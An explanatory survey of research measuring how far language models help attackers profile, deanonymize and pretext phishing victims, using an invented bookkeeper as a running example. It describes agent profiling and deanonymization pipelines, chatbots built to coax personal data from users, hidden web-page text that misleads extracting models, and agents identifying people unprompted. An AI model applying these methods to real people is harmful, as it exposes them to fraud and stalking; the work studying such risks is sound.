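# Measuring How Much Language Models Help Attackers Research Victims and Write Convincing Pretexts

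## What uplift means, and how a tailored deception is prepared

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the recipient has reason to trust and asks for a password, a payment or a click. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST gives several definitions of *phishing*, including "tricking individuals into disclosing sensitive personal information through deceptive computer-based means". Generic phishing sends the same message to thousands of addresses. Spear phishing uses a message written for one recipient or a small group. Unlike generic phishing, it requires facts about the recipient and a false story that fits those facts and gives the recipient a reason to act. Security researchers call this story a pretext.

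Until recently, researching a victim and writing a convincing pretext took a person hours. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can search, read, summarize and write, so they can take over part of that work. Uplift is the change in what attackers achieve, or in the time and money they spend, when they add a language model to the tools they would otherwise use.

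### One target, from selection to loss

Ingrid Solheim, an invented target, keeps the books for a roofing company with thirty employees and sings in a choir. The attacker begins by choosing her. She can approve payments, which makes her a better target than a roofer at the same firm, but a much worse one than the finance director of a bank.

The next step is reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target before an attack. Attackers do much of it through open-source intelligence (OSINT). The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) limits OSINT to "publicly or commercially available information", so it includes records that anyone can buy as well as those that anyone can read. In Solheim's case, the attacker might find a staff page, an entry on a professional network, a choir newsletter and a supplier's post about a finished roof.

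Then the attacker has to work out which traces belong to the target. Two other women in the region share her name, and a hobby-forum account under a nickname may or may not be hers. A message based on somebody else's life would make her suspicious. The result of this step is a profile, the compiled set of facts and inferences about one person. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Privacy* that each trace can look harmless alone while the collection reveals a good deal, and that profiling people this way in bulk used to be impractical because interpreting noisy, unstructured traces took too much expertise.

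After profiling the target, the attacker picks a pretext and only then writes the message. A supplier's changed bank details would suit Solheim's job. A message about the choir might interest her, but it would give her no reason to move company money. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of phishing text generated by language models, breaks a typical message into the pretext, the action it asks for, the cues that press the reader to comply (such as a deadline), and the means of taking that action (such as a link).

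The attacker still needs a sending account and a way to get the message past mail filters, which work on both human and machine prose. If filters stop 40 of 100 messages and six people click, the click rate is 6% of messages sent or 10% of messages delivered, so readers can't interpret a click rate unless the study states its denominator. Many clicks don't lead to a loss. Solheim still has to approve the payment or give up her password, and the attacker has to get the money out before the bank reverses the transfer.

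Researchers divide this sequence differently. Du and colleagues use four stages: investigation, planning, contact and execution. *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) uses three: collect, contact and compromise. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows a seven-stage chain from the defense company Lockheed Martin. In that chain, choosing Solheim, collecting facts about her and telling her apart from her namesakes would all count as reconnaissance. A finer division is more useful for measuring uplift, because a model might be excellent at reading newsletters but poor at deciding which Ingrid Solheim they mention.

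The relevant stages run from choosing a target to the message and the target's response. What an intruder later does inside a network, or how criminals launder the proceeds, matters only where it limits how many deceptions can be profitable.

### A difference between two conditions

Measuring uplift requires comparing a condition with the model to a baseline without it, though an older or freely available model can also serve as the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents three different uses of the term. The research organization RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserves the word for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. "Uplift" therefore refers to a different quantity in each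 of these sources.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, offer the most explicit definition. They call it harmful capability uplift, the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and express it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of the human with AI}}{\text{performance of the human alone}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model added nothing. The ratio needs the raw numbers beside it, because a rise from 1 to 5 victims per 1,000 messages gives $U = 5$, and so does a rise from 100 to 500, although the second adds a hundred times as many victims. The same caution applies to a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024). For the following two years, the NCSC expected "significant uplift" in social engineering (the manipulation of people into actions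 or disclosures) for novice criminals, and only "uplift" for highly capable states. It added "from low base" to the novices' rating, and a group that starts from a low base can gain more in proportion and still be less dangerous.

Uplift comes in three forms. An attacker may do something they could not do before, as when a fraudster who speaks no Norwegian writes to Solheim in good Norwegian. An attacker may do better at something they could already do, such as producing a more accurate profile or getting more recipients to click. Or an attacker may get the same result with less time and money and use the savings to pursue more targets.

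The literature has overlapping names for these forms of uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which includes new and improved skills, from "throughput uplift", which means greater scale and speed. Du and colleagues separate scaling up sophisticated attacks from making them possible for people without expertise. It is useful to keep all three forms separate because each shows up in a different measurement.

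A ratio is an awkward measure of new ability because $U$ is infinite if the unaided attacker scores zero. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. That seems right in principle, but in a small trial a zero can be luck. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

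Cheaper and wider attacks are the form that a test of message quality will miss. Suppose a criminal has 40 hours a week. Researching a person and writing to them by hand takes two hours, and one target in ten loses money. The number of victims is

$$\text{victims} = \frac{\text{hours available}}{\text{hours per target}} \times \text{share of targets who lose money}$$

which comes to $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ a week. Now add a model that cuts the work to six minutes a target and leaves the messages exactly as persuasive as they were. The criminal reaches 400 people and takes money from 40. Per message, uplift is nil ($U = 1$); per week, it is twentyfold. Even if the model's messages were only half as good, the week would still end with 20 victims.

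Something like this happened on a small scale before the current models existed. Hazell describes SNAP_R, an early machine-learning system that wrote phishing tweets six times faster than a human did, with a similar click rate. Hazell also explains that speed changes who is at risk. When attackers have to spend time and money personalizing each message, they focus on the few people who hold much of the wealth and power. Once each target takes less time and money, people like Solheim become worth targeting. Hazell estimated that a 2023 model could write 1,000 messages for ten dollars in under two hours.

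However, that figure covers only the writing step, and the arithmetic above assumed that nothing else limits the criminal. Suppose the criminal controls only enough bank accounts to collect from five victims a week. Then the gain falls from twentyfold to two and a half times. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this argument about real phishing in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck, because reported attacks did not surge after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but did drop suddenly in 2023, when a free provider of web domains shut down. This is weak evidence about attackers today, because the data are old and cover phishing of every kind, and slow adoption would have produced the same pattern, as the researchers acknowledge. The general argument still holds, because the slowest remaining step limits how many more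 victims a criminal can reach by using a model.

### Ability and willingness are different quantities

A developer can show that a model writes persuasive messages or builds accurate profiles without showing any uplift, because those results measure absolute ability. If a model compiles a correct profile of Solheim in four minutes and a paid records service delivers the same profile in two, the attacker gains nothing from the model at that step. But even a mediocre model can greatly help someone who writes badly.

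To separate these cases, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for three test conditions: people with search engines and other ordinary tools, the model alone, and people working with the model. The model-alone condition may be the most informative for tailored deception. If the model does as well alone as it does with a person, the person is only passing its output along, and the attacker's time no longer limits the number of targets.

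Many safety tests measure willingness, which is distinct from uplift, by recording whether a model complies with a harmful request or refuses it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful output, usually stops once the output appears, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what the same people could do with web search. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested how chat assistants handle the technical questions an attacker might ask, and reported compliance, accuracy and risk separately. Compliance was high, accuracy was moderate, and the risk, by their assessment, was also moderate. How much a refusal reduces uplift depends on what the attacker does next, since an attacker who can switch to an equally good model loses only a few minutes.

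### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can determine the result before the test starts. In an example with invented figures, people using a new model correctly identify the employer, town and job of 60 out of 100 strangers when given ten minutes for each.

| Baseline, with the same ten minutes | Correct out of 100 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine only | 20 | +40 |
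| Novice with a commercial people-search tool | 45 | +15 |
| Novice with a freely downloadable model | 55 | +5 |
| Skilled human investigator | 65 | −5 |

Uplift trials often give the control group internet access but no AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Either kind of AI access helps the control group, which lowers the measured uplift even though the model has not changed.

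People-search tools sell addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names compiled from public and purchased records. They did much of the collecting for reconnaissance long before language models arrived. A study that leaves them out overstates how much the model helps, because it counts work that an attacker could already buy.

A skilled human is the right comparison for quality, but the comparison is misleading if it leaves out cost. In the table, the investigator beats the model by five people in a hundred, but a petty criminal would not hire an investigator to defraud a bookkeeper. This baseline also helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of tailoring, which are often confused. Chen and colleagues repeat an industry figure of click-through rates up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Unless the traditional messages were tailored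 too, part of that gap may come from personalization, which a human could also have supplied.

A freely downloadable model is one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, stress that its developer cannot recall it and usually cannot see how people use it. They also describe marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what already exists, and insist that the comparison include existing defenses such as spam filters. They found Hazell's analysis incomplete by that standard because it covered neither existing defenses nor evidence of added risk. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) forecasts that most threat groups will use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, so a downloadable model is a realistic baseline for criminals. Some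 developers already use such comparisons. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, report that Microsoft compares its models with available open-weight ones, and Amazon compares its models with existing public research and tools.

This baseline can hide cumulative uplift because it shifts with each new model. If each of six successive models adds five correct identifications to the last, every release looks minor, but the attacker ends up 30 ahead of where the series began. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a post-AI baseline as one that includes the riskiest models already available, and a pre-AI baseline as one that leaves out modern systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which includes phishing among its scenarios, uses a pre-AI baseline with no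 significant use of AI. A developer needs the post-AI figure to decide whether to release one more model, while the roofing company needs the pre-AI figure to decide whether Solheim should telephone suppliers before she changes their bank details.

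## Building a profile from public traces

A language model can now perform all four operations needed to turn the scattered traces of someone like Ingrid Solheim into a profile. It collects text by searching the web or reading everything an account has posted. It extracts facts that the text states, such as an employer or a telephone number. It infers facts that the text only implies. For example, a forum user who complains every month about closing the books probably works in accounting. Finally, it reconciles the results by merging duplicates and choosing between conflicting claims, such as when an old page and a new one list different employers.

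Older software could already download pages in bulk and extract anything with a fixed format, so a model can save more work on inference and reconciliation.

### Extracting what people publish

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, tested extraction by itself. They gave ten models web pages about individuals and asked for eight kinds of information, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and work history. They also ran older tools on the same pages, including pattern matching, which looks for text in a known format.

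On 100 invented profiles, pattern matching and GPT-4 both found every email address, so the model added nothing. Phone numbers come in many formats, and GPT-4 scored 98% on them while pattern matching scored 36%. The older tools also did badly on facts with no fixed format, and the best of them scored 36% for a person's affiliation and 19% for occupation, measured by overlap with the correct wording. How much the model helps at this step therefore depends on which fact the attacker wants.

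These results deserve somewhat less weight because the models date from about 2023 and GPT-4 wrote the 100 invented profiles, which may have made them easy for it to read. Models did worse on real pages, especially with work histories.

The same study shows that the usual ways of disguising an email address do little to stop GPT-4 from recovering it. Of 100 computer science professors, 34 wrote words such as "AT" in place of the symbols, and 34 hid the address behind a link. GPT-4 recovered 97% of the addresses in the first group and 100% in the second. Another five professors replaced part of the address with a phrase like "my last name", and GPT-4 recovered four of them.

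Liu and colleagues propose a different defense, planting text that human visitors can't see but that tells a model to report a false address. On the invented profiles, this cut GPT-4's accuracy on email addresses from 100% to zero. The planted text didn't affect pattern matching, which still found 99% of the addresses, so the page owner had to disguise the address as well. The defense works only while models follow instructions they find in web pages. Developers are trying to remove that weakness because attackers use it to hijack other people's AI assistants, so the defense may not last.

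### Inferring what people only imply

Much of what a fraudster would like to know about Solheim is not stated explicitly on any page. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li et al., 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, a system built to see how much a model can infer from ordinary posts under a pseudonym. AutoProfiler combines four agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. One plans the next step, one fetches posts in small batches, one extracts and infers facts, and one merges the new facts into the profile and resolves contradictions. The system records the supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5 for each fact.

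The researchers ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments over five months of 2024. It inferred about 86 facts per user. For instance, one user revealed something about their height by worrying about fitting into a small sports car. Fewer than 5% of the users revealed an explicit identifier, but more than half of the inferred facts were sensitive, such as health problems or family troubles. Users who revealed the most sensitive things tended to reveal the least about their identity.

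Two of the researchers then checked a random sample of 1,000 facts and counted a fact as correct only if both agreed.

| AutoProfiler's confidence score | Share of facts | Judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 85% | 15.0–99.5% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 88% | 26.7–99.3% |
| 3 | 1.53% | 93% | 70.7–98.7% |
| 4 | 15.43% | 100% | 97.6–100% |
| 5 | 82.85% | 100% | 99.5–100% |

The two lowest rows are best ignored. Their intervals match the standard formula's results for samples of one and two facts, and a single fact cannot be 85% correct. The top two rows rest on roughly 980 facts and look almost too good because nobody knew the truth about these users. The checkers could judge whether a fact followed from the posts, but not whether the posts were honest or up to date.

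A second dataset gives a better idea of the error rate. It covers Twitter accounts whose owners are publicly known, including 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students. The team checked the facts inferred about these 120 people against their homepages and professional profiles. With GPT-4, 88% of the facts about researchers and 90% of those about students were right. GPT-5 reached 90% and 91%. The task was harder than with the Reddit users, because these users had posted much less and the team had masked names and places in their tweets. Even 90% accuracy is a problem for a fraudster, because if a story about Solheim depends on three facts and errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

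Splitting the work among four agents, as AutoProfiler does, seems to help. Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler with a single request that gave GPT-4 all of a user's text at once, using invented users with known attributes. AutoProfiler got the occupation right for 95% of users and the age for 81%, compared with 74% and 69% for the single request. A commercial extraction tool without a language model was right for 41% and 21%.

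The amount of text matters about as much as the method. An average of 88 LinkedIn profiles still fitted each Reddit user with fewer than 300 comments, compared with ten for users with more than 800. Each group contained only five people, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that the results for the 250 heavy users are a poor guide to someone like Solheim, who may have written thirty forum posts in her life.

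### An hour and thirty dollars

Du and colleagues report that AutoProfiler works more than 120 times faster than a human profiler and costs about a fiftieth as much. Both figures depend on the speed and cost of the human profiler used for comparison.

Both figures come from the Twitter accounts. GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per account, at June 2024 prices. To protect the users' privacy, the researchers did the human profiling themselves instead of hiring people. They estimated that it took about an hour per account and assumed a wage of $30 an hour. By these estimates, GPT-4 was about 120 times faster and 51 times cheaper.

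An hour is a long time for this task. The average Twitter account in the dataset held 123 posts of 21 words each, or roughly 2,600 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. The rest of the hour went on clicking, note-taking and searching the web. AutoProfiler did not search the web, so the person had a larger task. The comparison also leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the person's hour produced a better profile.

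If a person could do AutoProfiler's narrower job in ten minutes, the advantage would shrink to 20-fold in time and about ninefold in money. A fraudster might need even less time, because defrauding Solheim doesn't require 86 facts about her. But models have become cheaper since 2024, and a 20-fold saving would still change how many people an attacker could research. The figure of 120 is best read as a rough estimate made by people who knew what the machine could do.

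None of these comparisons includes people-search services. A model adds to those services by interpreting forum posts and newsletters that no data broker has interpreted.

### Asking the target

People will tell a chatbot some facts that never reach a public page. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 502 people. Each person chatted with one of twelve chatbots, which paired each of three freely downloadable models with each of four strategies. The benign chatbots just talked, the direct ones asked for personal information in every exchange, a third group gave the user something useful and then asked, and the reciprocal ones added sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people. Participants learned the study's real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

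The direct and useful chatbots collected the most facts. The reciprocal ones collected fewer, but still clearly more than the benign ones. These counts include some false details, and the researchers confirmed 40 cases by comparing chats with the recruitment platform's records or spotting obvious fakes. Of these, 33 came from the direct and useful chatbots and only four from the reciprocal ones. Participants also rated the reciprocal chatbots as the least risky of the three malicious kinds, and trusted them about as much as the benign ones. For an attacker who needs true facts, the reciprocal chatbots' sympathetic approach may well be better, even though it collects fewer facts.

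As a baseline without a chatbot, Zhan and colleagues used a form that invited people to share personal data in return for a more personalized chat. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% with the malicious chatbots. But a voluntary form is a weak baseline, because people skip forms, while these participants were being paid to hold a conversation. A human con artist in the same chat window would have been a more informative comparison, but the trial didn't include one. Most of what people disclosed was also fairly bland, with age, hobbies and country the most common.

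This method also needs the target's cooperation. A criminal who is after Solheim in particular has to get her to talk to the chatbot, but one who runs a popular free chatbot can choose victims from the people who use it.

### Putting a name to an account

The hobby-forum account that may or may not be Solheim's poses a different problem. Someone has to link a pseudonym to a real person, which researchers call deanonymization or re-identification. Two measures describe how well an attack does this:

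$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct names}}{\text{all names given}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct names}}{\text{all targets}}$$

An attack that names ten people out of a hundred and gets nine right has a precision of 90% and a recall of 9%. Naming people only when the evidence is strong usually gives an attacker higher precision but lower recall.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of whether language models can work out who is behind an online account. In the open test, an agent with web access tried to identify a person from a description compiled from that person's posts. The targets were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their public biographies. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the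 agent started.

The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to answer 86 times (the published counts omit one case). Precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The researchers estimate that a dedicated investigator could need hours for the same task. The human hour for AutoProfiler is also an estimate.

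Results elsewhere were weaker. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent identified 13 and misidentified five. Among 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, it identified only nine, probably because software engineers ask similar questions about job interviews.

The same agent also tried to identify scientists from partially redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about how they use AI. It named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct after checking by hand, but nobody can be sure because no answer key exists. The 33 were also the ones who had talked about their past research, and published papers make scientists unusually easy to find. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the full collection, which covers other occupations too, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

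The closed test comes nearer to Solheim's case, because it starts from a known person and looks for that person's pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model condenses each person's posts or profile into a short description.
2. **Search.** Software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It then retrieves the 100 closest candidates.
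3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest candidate or none, and a stronger model compares that candidate with the target in detail.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attack names nobody when the score falls below a chosen cutoff. A higher cutoff means fewer names and fewer mistakes.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
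| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step accounts for most of the gain at 99% precision. The jump from 0.1% to 45.1%, though, is due in good part to the weakness of the older method. That method was designed in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews, and it needs data in columns, so the researchers had to reduce each person to a checklist of 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages.

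*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the older method on data that suit the older method, Netflix ratings from a pool of 1,000 users. When eight of a target's ratings were known, the older method and OpenAI's GPT-5 both identified about 99% of users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 identified 79%, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 identified 53%, and the older method identified 56% or 60% depending on its settings. So a language model adds between nothing and about 20 percentage points when the data already come as a table, and the large uplift comes from its ability to read free text.

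In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to link the same person's comments in different Reddit film communities. Here too, people who wrote more were easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

### When most targets have no match

All of these Hacker News users had linked to their real names on their profiles. People who do that probably don't mind being found, and they are likely to write more freely about their jobs and cities than people who are hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their recall figures may be too high for real pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong names should be similar for those accounts, because a well-calibrated attack should not guess wrongly more often about an ordinary person.

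Another problem with precision is that every target in both Hacker News tests had a match, while many of a real attacker's targets have none. Solheim may never have opened a forum account, and the owner of a forum account may have no other public trace. Any name the attack gives for such a target is wrong, which lowers precision.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets who have a match. Of the targets with a match, the attack names a share $T$ correctly and a share $M$ wrongly. Of the targets without one, it names somebody anyway for a share $F$. Then

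$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}$$

In the open Hacker News test, $T = 226/338 \approx 0.67$ and $M = 25/338 \approx 0.07$. The test can't measure $F$ because every target had a match. Suppose $F$ is 5% and 100 of 1,000 targets have a match. The attack names 67 of those 100 correctly and 7 wrongly. It also names 45 of the other 900, all wrongly. Only 67 of its 119 names are correct, so precision falls from 90% to 56%.

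| Targets with a match, out of 1,000 | Correct names | Precision if $F$ = 5% | Precision if $F$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 334 | 84% | 71% |
| 100 | 67 | 56% | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 3% |

The 20% column is plausible. In the open test, the agent failed to find the right person in 111 cases, and in 25 of them (23%) it named somebody else instead of declining. When a target has no match, the agent can only decline or name the wrong person.

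An attacker can respond by raising the cutoff. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit accounts, splitting each account's history into an earlier and a later half and adding 5,000 accounts with no match. They report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still have a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision.

A test on 5,000 accounts is too small to support that claim. To keep 90% precision with so few real matches, the attack could name somebody for at most about one unmatched target in a million. Even if it named nobody among the 5,000, the true rate of false names could still be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence, which would put precision at about 1.5%. The test shows that a strict cutoff removes most false names, but it can't show that the attack works when matches are extremely rare.

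How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. A fraudster who sends a thousand messages loses little when one of them mentions the wrong hobby, but someone who wants to find and harm a particular anonymous critic needs much higher precision, because a wrong match may lead them to harm a stranger.

### Agents in late 2026

AgentDoxx, which Wen and Li published in October 2026, tests newer agents and tries to separate what a model finds from what it already knows. The researchers collected facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, using the pages those people had linked. A model then wrote an invented interview around each person's facts, and reviewers redacted the direct identifiers. The agents had to identify the interviewee without access to the original forum. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews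 from real ones.

The five best of 15 model configurations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used freely downloadable models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The best commercial models therefore gave an attacker almost no uplift over downloadable ones on this task.

Without web search, three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of the people from memory. This result would not carry over to Solheim, since models remember people who have attracted some public attention. With search, agents succeeded in more than 88% of cases once the right person had appeared in their search results, so finding the right page was evidently harder than recognizing it.

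Wen and Li also looked at whether an attacker can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Across six configurations, 18% to 45% of all the names offered were correct, but among names the model had marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker can apply this filter with no extra effort, so overall accuracy understates how useful these agents are. However, the reliability of the confidence labels varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "High" answers were right 44% of the time, compared with 97% for its "Very High" answers. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost web access, the precision of its "Very High" answers fell from 99% to 55%. This weakens the argument that the rate of wrong names carries over from one setting to another. It may carry over for some models and not others, and an attacker without an answer key can't easily find out which.

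When the researchers instructed the agents to protect privacy, accuracy on the interviews in that experiment fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. In 37% of the replies that withheld a name, however, the agent had already found it. An evaluation that scores only final answers would count these replies as failures and so underestimate the agents' ability to identify people.

Agents can also identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents an ordinary analysis task on invented records that contained a hidden link to a person. They did not ask the agents to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 made the link in 16 of 20 cases. A safeguard that detects requests to identify someone would miss these cases.

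### How profiles go wrong

Profiles contain several kinds of error, and the tests catch some of them much better than others.

Namesakes cause the error that is hardest to catch. If a model mixes Ingrid Solheim the bookkeeper with Ingrid Solheim the dentist, every fact in the profile may be true of one woman or the other. Checking each fact against its source will not reveal the mistake, because the sources are genuine. Du and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced a tenth of each invented user's comments with other users' comments, and accuracy dropped only slightly. But random strangers are easier to weed out than a woman with the same name in the same region, so the result is only mildly reassuring. A test of namesake errors would have to deliberately choose targets with common names.

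Some facts in a profile may have been correct once but are now out of date. Solheim may have left the choir two years ago, or the firm may have changed its supplier. A test that compares a profile with its source text will score an outdated fact as correct, as the checks on AutoProfiler's Reddit profiles would have done. Outdated facts harm a pretext more than they harm re-identification. Knowing someone's former employer can still help identify them, but a message about last year's supplier will look odd to the person who pays the bills.

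Models also invent details, such as a plausible university when the sources name none. How often this happens in open-source research is largely unknown. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty raised invented details as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced them. It found a rate of 4%, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce. The review also found that researchers had studied collection and analysis far more than verification, and that the field had no shared benchmark.

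Finally, people lie about themselves, as some of the chatbot users did, and this may lead a model to false conclusions. As a defense, Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in the interviews with plausible false ones, which halved average accuracy. But several of the stronger agents detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors, and still named the right person.

Whether these errors show up in a result depends on the scoring rules. Liu and colleagues included pages on which a piece of information was missing. A model that supplied an email address for someone who had published none got a zero, and a model that reported no address got full marks. A test that asks only for facts known to exist can't measure how often a model invents missing ones, just as a test in which every target has a match can't measure how often it identifies a stranger when there is no match.

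## Answering security questions about a stranger

A security question asks for a personal fact as proof of identity, a method called knowledge-based authentication. If Ingrid Solheim's email provider resets her password for anyone who can name her city of birth, a fraudster with a profile of her can get in without deceiving her. The fraudster poses as her to the provider and can then read the roofing company's real invoices.

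Answering a security question is a narrower task than building a profile, because it requires one particular fact, and other facts about the person help only if they narrow down the answer.

An attacker can get the answer in three ways. The first is to guess the most common answers, which takes no knowledge of Solheim. The second is to know her personally, as a colleague or an ex-husband would. The third is to look the answer up. Bonneau, Just and Matthews (2010), in *What's in a Name?*, distinguish "trawling" attackers, who try common answers on many strangers' accounts, from "targeted" ones, who go after one person. Targeted attacks, they wrote, "are powerful but do not scale". That was a reasonable assumption in 2010, when a person had to do the research, but language models make it doubtful.

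### Guessability

Many services lock an account after a few wrong answers, so what matters is how often the right answer is among the first few guesses. Put the possible answers in order of likelihood, with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3$ and so on. An attacker who has $k$ guesses and knows nothing about the target does best to try the $k$ likeliest answers, and succeeds with probability

$$G_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

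This sum is the question's guessability. Bonneau, Just and Matthews call it the marginal success rate. They prefer it to measures such as the average number of guesses, because those include rare answers that no trawling attacker would try. If half of all users gave the same answer and everyone else gave a unique one, the average number of guesses would be very large, but one guess would open half the accounts.

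A profile changes the probabilities. Let $p_i(f)$ be the probability of the $i$-th likeliest answer given the facts $f$ in the profile. Then

$$G_k(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(f)$$

and the difference $G_k(f) - G_k$ is what research on the target adds.

Suppose Solheim's provider asks for her city of birth and allows three guesses. The attacker has read in the choir newsletter that she sang in a children's choir in Ålesund. With invented probabilities, the three best guesses might look like this:

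| Guess | Without a profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| First | Oslo, 15% | Ålesund, 60% |
| Second | Bergen, 7% | Molde, 8% |
| Third | Trondheim, 5% | Oslo, 4% |
| Guessability | 27% | 72% |

The research adds 45 percentage points, but not all of that is uplift from a language model. If the same attacker would have reached 60% in the same time with only a search engine, the model accounts for 12 of the 45 points.

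The 72% success rate also depends on the newsletter being about the right woman. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it describes a namesake. In that case, the three guesses succeed only 17% of the time, mostly because one of them is Oslo. The overall success rate is then $0.8 \times 72\% + 0.2 \times 17\% = 61\%$. Having a profile can't lower an attacker's average success rate if they weigh the evidence correctly, because they can still fall back on common answers, but it can if they trust a bad profile too much.

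### What people could do without a model

Bonneau, Just and Matthews used census data, pet registers, school lists and 269 million names from public Facebook profiles to estimate how easily answers to security questions can be guessed. They report results in bits, which convert to the following percentages.

| Type of answer | Found in three guesses |
|---|---|
| South Korean surname | 46% |
| British city | 14% |
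| Norwegian surname | 3.3% |
| Name of a pet in Los Angeles | 3.3% |
| US surname | 2.0% |
| British primary school | 0.07% |

A security question that is hard to guess can still be easy to research. An attacker guessing the maiden name of Solheim's mother would start with Hansen and be right about 3% of the time. Which British primary school someone attended is nearly impossible to guess, but an attacker who finds an old class photograph online needs only one try.

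Knowing even one fact about a person makes guessing easier. Three guesses find about 3.6% of surnames among people with typically Spanish first names, compared with 1% among Facebook users in general. The researchers describe this gain as a rough doubling, but the values in their table imply a larger one.

The answers people type can differ from the true ones in population records. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) drew on hundreds of millions of answers that Google users had registered. These were even easier to guess than the distribution of surnames in the population would suggest, in large part because many users don't answer truthfully. Of the users who admitted to giving false answers, 37% said they did it to make the answers harder to guess. Giving false answers had the opposite effect overall, because people tend to invent the same ones. (Google's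 blog post describes the 37% as a share of all people, which is a much larger claim.) *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) also found untruthful answers among 3.9 million leaked from a dating website.

With ten guesses, an attacker would find 6.9% of birth cities and 14.6% of fathers' middle names, according to the blog post *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015). The rates vary widely between groups, and among Korean-speaking users ten guesses would find 39% of birth cities. If a service asked for both the city and the middle name, the attacker would get both right only about 1% of the time, the product of the two rates.

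Asking a second question also makes it harder for honest users to pass. About 79% of them remembered the city and 74% the middle name, but only 59% would remember both. Users did even worse on harder questions, and only 9% could recall their frequent flyer number. Overall, 40% of English-speaking US users failed to recall their answers when they needed them.

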